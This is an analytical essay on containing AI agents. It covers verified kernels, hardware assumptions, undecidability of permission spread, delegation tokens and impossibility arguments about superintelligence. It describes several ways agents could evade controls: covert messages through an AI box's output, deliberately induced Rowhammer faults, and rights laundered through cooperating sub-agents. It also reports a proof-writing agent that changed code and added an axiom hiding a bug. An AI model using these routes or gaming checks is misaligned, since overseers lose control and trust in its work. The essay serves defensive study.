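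If a finite program has no flaw that breaks its specification, no agent can find one, however capable it is. A proof that the program meets its specification covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, as it did for the service that adds positive numbers. But the proof might rest on a misunderstanding, which leaves some doubt about whether the program is flawless, so an audit or a red team is still worthwhile after the proof is finished.

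I would put more weight on this argument than on the helicopter, but it covers only programs and specifications. It doesn't cover the machines that agents run on, or the things their owners want that nobody has written down.

### Harms that the specification omits

Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, identifies two gaps that formal verification leaves open, one between what people want and the formal specification, and one between the formal model and the real machine.

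Kumar's own example shows how easily a specification can leave a gap. It is a box for an AI whose only task is to factor a number n into two primes, p and q. Half the time, at random, the box erases the AI's answer and rewards the AI if the answer was right. The other half, it prints the answer and gives no reward. This is meant to leave the AI nothing to gain from influencing whoever reads the output. The specification takes about ten lines, and Kumar reports a proof that the final x86 machine code satisfies it. But the box checks that p × q = n only when it erases the answer. Otherwise it prints whatever two numbers the AI gives it, and because they can be any length, they can encode a message of any length. Whether the AI would send one depends on how the rewards shaped it, which no theorem about the box covers.

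Defenders of formal verification can reply that anyone who reads those ten lines can see the problem, and that one more check would fix most of it. Reviewing a short specification is much easier than reviewing the code. Heiser concedes that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because the expectations are informal, but proving particular properties such as integrity brings the specification closer to those expectations.

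This objection is a bigger problem for proving that an AI is safe than for access control, because "this program cannot write to that memory" is easy to state exactly, whereas nobody knows how to state "this agent does no harm". But it also applies to access control when people assemble a system from many parts. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, argues that every component may behave exactly as proved while the whole remains unpredictable. The seL4 team's tools partly address this by generating permissions from a diagram of components and channels and proving that the permissions match it, but someone still has to show that the diagram prevents the harm.

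### Drivers and hardware

Most of the code in a working system is outside the kernel, and some of it can get around the kernel's checks. A network card that writes directly to memory can overwrite the kernel if its driver gives it the wrong address. Engineers normally prevent this with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. Heiser relies on it to keep unverified drivers from harming the rest of the system, but the proof doesn't cover the IOMMU in any of seL4's verified configurations.

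Researchers have since shown that proofs can reach much further down. Kumar describes a verified compiler running on a verified processor, which leaves only the tools that turn the circuit design into hardware, the external memory and the requirements to be trusted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved a theorem about every byte of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. They started from the official model of the RISC-V processor and added models of memory, devices and power failures. The two kernels now have almost complementary proofs:

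| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 8,500 lines of C in the first proof | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Boot and assembly code | assumed correct | proved |
| Several processor cores | not covered | covered |
| Direct memory access | assumed harmless | covered for the modelled disk |
| Leaks between programs | excluded on some processors, except through timing | not covered |
| Labour | 11 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |

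The xv6 theorem also covers a sandbox. A user can run any program in it, and the program can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already opened for it. Because the program can still write to the screen and could display a fake command prompt, the theorem doesn't cover what appears on the screen until the next restart.

A model of the hardware can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies in 77 tests. For instance, their model disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated one could reorder them. They also found an error in the official processor model. They corrected the serious mistakes and repaired the proofs, but tests can't show that no discrepancies remain.

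The software's security also depends on the physical chip it runs on. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave, and gives Rowhammer as an example, in which a program's heavy use of memory corrupts data it has no right to change. Unlike a cosmic ray, which causes faults at random, an agent that can run programs could try to cause such a fault deliberately, and a more able agent would be better at it. Whether the hardware can be trusted to work therefore depends on the agent's ability, unless the chip resists everything software can do to it.

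### What a proof costs

The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and came to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. That is about 24 lines of proof for each line of code, and the whole collection has since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size n. Splitting the specification into k equal modules would, at best, reduce it to

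$$k \cdot \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}.$$

If a conventional kernel's specification were a thousand times the size of seL4's, proving the kernel correct in one piece would take a million times the labour, or 11 million person-years. Dividing it into a thousand modules would cut this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original.

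However, Heiser says that the seL4 proof cost no more than conventional engineering of high-assurance systems, and the conventional approach yields no guarantee. Most software also needs no proof if a verified kernel isolates it. Carmakers and defence contractors already use seL4 on this basis, and the Chinese company NIO has sold electric cars with it since 2024. But adoption is slow. seL4 has no file system, network code or drivers of its own, and most of the successful projects involved its creators or their former students. Kumar said in 2019 that proof down to the hardware is feasible but very far from typical software development, and nearly all software in use still lacks such a proof.

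AI has changed the cost more than anything else. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had Claude agents write the xv6 proofs for less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rental of some cloud machines. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and the agents produced most of the 1.6 million lines. Changes to the code can break proofs, but after 25 updates to xv6, the agents repaired them in a median of 35 minutes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. People had already stated those theorems, however, and stating the right ones is a large part of the work.

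The xv6 project ran into this problem repeatedly. The agents were good at finishing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to build them from, and several times the researchers threw away days of work and restarted with a more precise goal. In one case, an agent that couldn't prove a function correct changed the code and added a new axiom, which hid a real bug it hadn't noticed. Near the end, the researchers asked whether all the parts were finished and learned that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every restart. The proof checker had accepted the theorem because it was true given that assumption. An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, in a long list that nobody had read to the end.

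These mistakes are dangerous if the AI writing the proofs is untrusted. To guard against them, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it. For the main xv6 theorem, these come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. That is a lot of reading, but less than 2% of the whole development. An automatic report lists every axiom used.

### Who gains when AI does the searching

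AI also finds flaws, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they got out through a package proxy. seL4 has had similar attention, and in *seL4 News* the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems that version 17.0.0 fixes. The Foundation doesn't explain how Anthropic found them, but it says the work on that release went into configurations without proofs and into code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations.

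If that pattern holds, which side AI helps depends on whether the software has been proved to meet its specification. In unproved software, better searching uncovers flaws that earlier attackers missed. Defenders can run the same search first, but they have to find every exploitable flaw and install the fix on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. In proved software, a better search for violations of the specification finds nothing, so the attacker has to look for flaws in the assumptions behind the proof. Writing a proof also uncovers flaws. Work on the xv6 proofs found 11 bugs, several of which crashed the kernel, in a system that instructors and students had been reading for years.

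Making proofs easier to write therefore favours the defender, but only where someone writes them. Dalrymple wants this done soon, and gives the example of adding verified drivers for Nvidia's chips to seL4, which would take a lot of labour that AI could partly supply. A company that runs agents is in a better position than most defenders because it chooses the software between its agents and everything else. It could put a verified kernel and a small verified gate there without waiting for the rest of the industry. But it cannot choose the software on the systems its agents reach through the gate, which belong to other people and mostly run unverified code.

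## Can one tell in advance how far permissions will spread?

A verified kernel enforces the current permissions, but those can change while the system runs. An agent that splits its work among sub-agents has to give them some access, and they may pass access on to others. Someone who lets an agent read a folder would like to know who else could end up reading it. Even if each transfer follows the rules, together they may lead to a result nobody wanted.

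*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can tell in general how far permissions will spread, but people often overstate this result.

### Rules for changing the matrix

Their model starts from Lampson's access matrix, with permissions called rights and resources called objects. Subjects count as objects too, so one program can have rights over another. They add a fixed list of commands to the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a series of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are to enter or delete a right in a cell, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. Commands have no loops and can't check that a right is absent. They can run in any order, so the model covers every possible agent, much as the oracle does in Moon and Varshney's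 proof.

For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

$$\text{SHARE}(x, y, f):\ \text{if } own \in A[x,f], \text{ enter } read \text{ into } A[y,f].$$

Suppose Sam and Joe are two agents, and Joe has started a helper. Their rights to one of Sam's files change as follows:

| | Sam | Joe | Joe's helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam creates the file | own | | |
| Sam shares it with Joe | own | read | |
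| Joe tries to share it with the helper | own | read | |

Joe's attempt fails because Joe can read the file but doesn't own it. If SHARE required *read* instead of *own*, the attempt would succeed, and the helper could pass the file on to anything it started.

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, leads to a leak. By this definition, Sam leaks the right to read when he shares the file with Joe, even though this sharing is harmless. The safety question is therefore useful only if we set aside the subjects trusted not to give the right away. Harrison and colleagues did this by deleting those subjects from the matrix. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call this incorrect, because others can still use a trusted subject as a go-between.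 Their approach is to keep trusted subjects in the matrix but not let them start any command. If Sam is trusted and has already shared the file with Joe, nobody else can ever read it under the owner-only rule, but anyone might be able to read it eventually if readers can share.

### How a matrix can imitate a computer

The answer is obvious in Sam's case, but no algorithm can find it in every case. Harrison and colleagues showed this by using a matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, moves left or right and changes its state, all by fixed rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

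Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself. The subject for the cell under the head also has a right over itself that stands for the head's current state.

Suppose the tape reads W X Y Z, and the head is on the second cell in state q. When the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, moves left and switches to state p. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that A[s₂, s₂] contains q and X. It then replaces q and X in A[s₂, s₂] with Y, and adds p to A[s₁, s₁]. The matrix now represents the tape W Y Y Z with the head on the first cell. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, another command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

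At most one command can run at each stage, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system.

The proof works only if a single command can do several things and new subjects can be created without limit. Systems in which agents can keep creating agents meet the second condition.

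### What the theorem does and does not rule out

The theorem shows that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every protection system and every starting matrix. Writing a separate algorithm for each system doesn't solve the problem, because Harrison and colleagues show that no algorithm can handle every starting matrix for one particular system, which they built to imitate a machine that can run any program.

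The theorem doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe or impossible to prove safe. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a small example of a system that is provably safe. Alice owns a file, but nobody, including Alice, has the right to read anything. The only command that grants *read* requires the subject who runs it to have *read* already, so nobody can ever gain that right. Harrison and colleagues said that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases.

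Nor does the theorem give a clever agent any new power, since the monitor still refuses whatever the current matrix doesn't allow. The difficulty is for the people who choose the rules, who may be unable to find out whether any sequence of commands leads to a leak. If one does, a more able agent is more likely to find it, especially if it is long. (Whether anyone can predict what an agent will do with the rights it has is a separate question, with its own undecidability result.)

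Real computers can hold only a limited number of subjects, so for them the question is always decidable in principle, but answering it may be impractical. With 10 agents, 20 objects and 5 kinds of right, the matrix has 1,000 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even without commands that create anything, so the time any general method needs probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

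### Rules simple enough to check

One way to make the question decidable is to allow only commands that perform a single primitive operation. No command can then both create an object and give somebody a right to it. New objects therefore start out interchangeable, and the analysis needs to consider very few of them. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original proof, which ignored deletions even though a right that a subject loses and regains counts as a leak. The result still holds with a somewhat higher limit. For 4 rights, 3 subjects and 10 objects, their formula gives a limit of 268 commands.

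However, Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". In such a system, a program that creates a file gets no rights to it, not even ownership.

Safety remains undecidable even in systems where rights can be added but never deleted, according to a 1978 result by Harrison and Ruzzo listed in *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes.

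More realistic rules can be easy to check. Li and Tripunitara argue that, contrary to a common belief, safety can be decidable when owners control who gets access. They give an algorithm that checks safety in the Graham–Denning scheme, an early set of such rules that includes ownership and transferable rights. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the system's size, but it applies only if designers use the scheme's own commands.

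The take-grant model allows an even faster test. It represents the system as a graph, with arrows from subjects to the things they have rights over. A *take* right over something lets a subject copy any right that thing has, and a *grant* right lets the subject give that thing any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and remove rights they hold. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) shows how to test whether a subject can obtain a right in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new subjects.

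If everything in the graph is a subject, the test is simple. Subject p can obtain a right to q if somebody already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects p to that holder. Surprisingly, it doesn't matter which way the arrows point. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives an example in which a has a grant right over c, and c has a right over b that a wants. Although a can't take anything from c, it can get that right in four steps:

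1. a creates d, with take and grant rights over it.
2. a gives c the grant right over d.
3. c gives d its right over b.
4. a takes that right from d.

Suppose a is an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, and c is one of its workers. The orchestrator was only supposed to pass rights down, but it can also get rights back if the worker helps. The worker gives the rights to a new sub-agent, and the orchestrator takes them from there.

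This assumes that the worker cooperates. Snyder also worked out when a subject can steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder giving it away. To do this, the subject must be able to obtain a take right over a holder. It is safer to assume that AI agents will cooperate fully, since an injected instruction may be enough to make them do so.

The model is fast partly because it leaves so much out. Its rules can't express conditions such as "up to 100 euros", "until Friday" or "after approval". In a team whose orchestrator has a grant right over every worker, all the agents are connected, so the test shows that each agent could obtain any right that any of them holds. This is correct but doesn't help much in designing the team.

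### Delegation that can only narrow

Recent work on agents mostly avoids the analysis by restricting the hand-overs, so that the limit is known in advance. Let C₀ be the set of effects that the user allows the first agent to cause. Whenever an agent delegates, the new grant has to lie within its own:

$$C_0 \supseteq C_1 \supseteq C_2 \supseteq \dots$$

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves by induction that no agent in the chain can then cause an effect outside C₀. Rights still leak in the 1976 sense, because each new sub-agent gets entries it didn't have before. But these rights never exceed what the user granted, however many or capable the sub-agents are.

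*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes how this could work for a holiday. The user gives a coordinating agent a capability token for a trip to Paris with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token to hold seats worth up to $1,500. Each token is signed and tied to the one it came from, so the airline can check that every step narrowed the permissions. No agent can pay for anything until the user approves the plan.

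Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total. The coordinator in this example has at least four helpers, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave each of them $1,500, every token would be within the user's limit, but together the helpers could spend $6,000. Wei and Xiong's remedy is a shared ledger in which every agent must reserve an amount before spending it. In effect, this applies the earlier payment gate to the whole team.

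Their proof also assumes that each credential lists the actual restrictions, rather than a vague label such as "may send mail", and that the service receiving it can check them. Current practice often falls short. In A2A, a common protocol for communication between agents, a signed card shows who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. Checking the restrictions takes little time. Wei and Xiong cite an extension of A2A that verifies a chain of grants in about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

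In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), software outside the model narrows permissions, rather than the agents themselves. It gives each sub-agent only the permissions that both its parent and its assigned role have, and nobody can widen them during the session. Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower with the system than without it, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. The system includes several other checks, so these figures don't measure the effect of narrowing alone. The guarantee also covers only one session, and an attack split across two sessions got through.

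Another drawback of narrowing is that if no sub-agent can have more access than its parent, the agent at the top needs every permission that any agent below it will use. The orchestrator of a large team then has far more access than its own work requires, which violates the principle of least privilege. A human manager, by contrast, can ask a pharmacist for help without having keys to the pharmacy.

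*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be competent to use a permission without being able to judge who else should have it. In principle, such rules could also let an orchestrator pass on a permission that it can't use itself. But if the orchestrator also writes its sub-agents' instructions, being unable to use the permission directly would take away little of its power.

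### Permissions that outlive their task

A permission can be narrow and still last too long. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, follows a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second. A monitor called PORTICO enforces a contract that someone has written for the task:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't allow them.
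3. It asks for the second file, which the contract lists as available on request. PORTICO issues a temporary capability token.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass, so PORTICO cancels the token.
5. The agent tries to use the token again, and PORTICO refuses.

The agent must not be able to fake the event that ends a permission. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any statement by the model that the subtask is finished.

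Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Once the subtasks were over, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. The two designs should produce exactly this result, and ten attempts is a small sample. The more useful finding is that both versions completed the same tasks, so withdrawing permissions didn't prevent any from being completed, although an agent that needs a file again has to wait for a new grant.

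Delegation makes access harder to withdraw. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a saved copy of a document remains after the agent loses access to the original. When an agent has received access through two parents, one system they describe maintains that access until no valid path to it is left. This prevents one parent's change of plan from disrupting the other's work, but it also means that neither parent can end the access alone.

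News of a withdrawal also has to reach whoever checks the token. As Subramanian and Sengupta explain, a service that checks tokens entirely offline has almost no way to detect that one has been withdrawn. If it checks with a central service each time, every transaction takes longer and depends on the network. Tokens that expire quickly reduce the problem, but an agent on a long job then has to keep getting new ones. Withdrawing an agent's permission to read a document also doesn't erase what the agent has already read.

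### Fixing every permission before the start

The question of this section has a trivial answer if no command can enter a right once the system is running. The starting matrix then shows everything that each agent will ever be allowed to do. (What a team can achieve by combining those permissions takes a further analysis.)

Fixed permissions suited the seL4 helicopter, but someone usually has to grant an agent's permissions before its plan exists. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that has to draft a report from approved records, which it could do locally or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. If the owner permits both, the agent may disclose records unnecessarily. Permitting only local work leaves the agent stuck if it turns out to need the service. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked legitimate work that temporary grants made possible.

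As a compromise, PORTICO's contract fixes in advance everything the agent could request but activates only what the current subtask needs. Anyone can read the upper limit from the contract before the agent starts, and most of the time the agent has less access than that. The agent still can't get anything the contract leaves out, so whoever writes it has to anticipate the useful requests as well as the dangerous ones.

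Policy authors can also make mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy. Santos-Grueiro tried PORTICO with faulty contracts, and when a contract listed a file it shouldn't have, the monitor treated that file as permitted.

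## Does the theory of computation make containment impossible?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem is about access rules. A better-known argument applies the same kind of mathematics to the agent itself. Its conclusion is that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusual definition of "contain".

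### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Reading the code may not settle it either. For example, a few lines of code can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stop if they find any. That program never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

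Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then a program D could take the code of any program P and use H to check whether P halts when run on its own code. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

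In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every login program whether it accepts exactly one password. Checking whether the program's code is longer than 100 lines is easy, because that depends only on the text.

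### Cohen's virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied Turing's argument to virus scanners. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. If a scanner could tell for every program whether it is a virus, someone could write a program that runs the scanner on itself and infects other programs only if the scanner labels it safe. The scanner would be wrong about this program, which infects nothing if it is labeled a virus and infects other programs if it is labeled safe.

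Cohen added that one can write a scanner to detect any particular virus and a virus to evade any particular scanner. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that people have to redefine the problem and aim for what works well in practice. That is reasonable for ordinary viruses, but a scanner's success depends on who writes the viruses, so success against ordinary ones gives little assurance against a much abler author.

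The longer *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) also contains a less-quoted positive result. If a group of users shares no information with anyone outside, no virus can spread beyond the group, even one that no scanner recognises. But Cohen called isolation unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work, and tested what happens without it. In each of five experiments on a Unix system whose users shared programs as usual, the virus obtained all system rights within an hour, without exploiting any flaw in the software.

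### *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*

The argument about AI comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which models a superintelligent machine as a program R. The program receives an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

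They divide this task between two functions. Harm(R, D) answers whether running R on D would harm humans, which they call the harming problem. Control(R, D) blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. Their proof that Harm can't exist goes like this:

1. Suppose Harm always finishes and answers correctly, for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people.
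3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it gets to its second instruction, which happens only if T halts.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T halts:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

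Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any program and that HarmHumans() is among its instructions. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, and that even in the best case an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" rate of error remains. In its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society turned this into the claim that control would be "fundamentally impossible".

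A sealed computer with no connections doesn't count as containment in this sense, because it also blocks everything harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues don't claim that sealing an AI off is impossible. They mention a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and object that total isolation would mean losing the AI's benefits. Their proof assumes that isolation is possible. Step 3 works only because T can't affect the world while it runs, and they also require Harm to simulate the agent without any outside effect.

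### One program or all programs

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Its main objection is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining AI, notes that the 2021 result covers only arbitrary programs.

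*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests working around the same theorem by starting from a few operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many programs that provably have the property, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does.

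The objection has a gap, however, because a single fixed program can still be unpredictable in general if it runs whatever program it receives as input. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can simulate any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than humans at every routine task wouldn't need to. This is unconvincing for today's agents, many of which have a code interpreter because their owners want them to write and run new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs couldn't deal with problems such as epidemics or climate change. They don't appear to have published an answer to CSER.

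Real computers are finite, but as with access rules, this doesn't help much, because one megabit of memory already has about 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer state by state would take a much bigger one, which somebody would then have to check too.

A newer version of the argument concerns agents that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Having one general AI supervise another doesn't solve this, since the supervisor is just as hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a verifier approves whenever everything it has examined is correct, it will approve every system in some endless sequence of unsafe ones. But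 that theorem covers only verifiers that test behaviour on a finite set of inputs, whereas a proof works from the code and can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof for the 100-euro gate does.

### Blocking an action without predicting it

CSER could have made a stronger reply, which was already in print when Alfonseca and colleagues published. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. No algorithm can tell in advance which programs comply. The same reduction proves this, with an instruction to write to the boot sector in place of HarmHumans(). Yet a monitor can enforce the policy on every program by checking each write just before it happens.

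The payment gate works in the same way. Suppose the second instruction of HaltHarm is a request to pay 1,000 euros, and nobody can work out whether T halts:

| | If T halts | If T never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from Harm | harmful | harmless |
| Advance checker that refuses when unsure | refuses the program | refuses the program |
| Payment gate | refuses the payment | receives no request |

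The gate enforces the cap in both cases without having to determine which one applies. Control requires judging the whole run before it starts, so the halting problem applies to it. Moon and Varshney's proof that covers every agent also needs no prediction, because it allows for every sequence of actions. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the agent rewrites itself between requests, as long as it can't rewrite the gate. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the impossibility theorem may not apply if a fixed monitor limits how a system may change itself, though the system loses some capacity to improve itself.

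Alfonseca and colleagues set formal verification aside because it works only for highly restricted programs. With a gate, however, only the gate needs verifying, and its designer can make it as restricted as they like. The agent behind it can remain general and opaque.

A system can sometimes enforce a policy that even a monitor can't check. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a secret file, and a policy that untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file didn't exist. Checking this would mean comparing what a program does with what it would have done without the file, which is undecidable. But the system can rewrite each program so that its listing of the folder leaves the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others no longer see it, so the system doesn't have to determine which programs would have reacted to it.

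A gate that waits until the last moment to check each action can leave a job half finished. For example, it may refuse a hotel booking after the agent has paid for the flights, and somebody then has to undo the purchase. A check in advance would have revealed the problem before the agent spent any money.

### The cost of refusing when in doubt

Some programs need judging before they run, for instance when an agent writes software for a machine that has no gate. A checker that always answers and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones, since otherwise it would decide an undecidable question. It must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, adding them to the checker as a list of exceptions would make it perfect, which is impossible.

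So Alfonseca and colleagues are right that errors will remain, but every error can be the refusal of a harmless action. One of them, Iyad Rahwan, warns in the press release that a containment algorithm might get stuck, leaving its operators unsure whether it is still analysing the threat. This is a problem for a checker that simulates the agent and waits for the result, but a deadline solves it if the checker refuses whenever time runs out.

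Hamlen and colleagues give a crude example of a cautious checker, which enforces "every program eventually stops" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. It wrongly refuses a program that takes 101. The theorem doesn't establish how much useful work such refusals prevent, and a program's author can often rewrite it until the checker accepts it. For example, an agent's loop isn't guaranteed to end, but Melo and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of steps guarantees it. Programmers put up with such refusals every day, because the type checkers in many languages reject some programs that would have run without error. A more able agent should be better at finding versions that pass, so refusals may prevent less useful work as agents become more capable.

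Cohen was less hopeful about cautious rules for sharing information, such as giving a program's output the lowest trust rating of any of its inputs. Ratings tend to fall over time under this rule, and Cohen expected such systems to become less and less useful for sharing until they approached complete isolation. An agent that constantly reads strangers' emails would have this problem almost immediately, because nearly everything it wrote would count as untrusted.

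### Harm is not a single instruction

The 2021 proof is short because it represents harm as a single instruction, HarmHumans(). Containment would be easy if all harm came from one recognisable instruction, because a gate could block it and allow everything else. But real harm usually comes from actions that are permitted for good reasons, such as sending a message or changing a line of code, and whether they do harm depends on the circumstances.

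Even much narrower definitions can fail to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how people break the encryption that banks use. The question could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the text alone may not show which.

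To answer correctly every time, Harm would need a model of the whole world, including how everyone would respond to the agent's actions. Nobody has such a model, so nobody could build Harm even if the halting problem were decidable.

Melo and colleagues propose passing each output of an AI through a judge function and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always finishes running, this provably ensures that only approved outputs get out. They admit that here too the main difficulty is defining the judge. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, goes further and cites philosophers who hold that no set of rules can capture morality. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, include this claim in their survey but mark it as unproven.

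The problem with "harm", proven or not, is much more serious for access control than the halting problem, because the written rules a gate enforces will omit some harms.

### Arguments from incompleteness

Some authors rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead of the halting problem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

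Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, uses a version of this theorem to argue that some forbidden prompts will get past any set of guardrails, the filters that decide which prompts an AI system may answer. The unprovable statements in the proof have the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify it for one of them, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs, find the first verified case, and output that prompt. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and a million takes only 20 bits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the verified statement that every program that outputs this prompt is longer.

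This is a sound argument about the length of programs, but it doesn't show that any forbidden prompt gets through. A filter that blocks every prompt stops all the forbidden ones without proving anything about program length. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of filters that also let people ask useful questions, and the ambiguity of language is a better reason to believe it than Gödel's theorem is.

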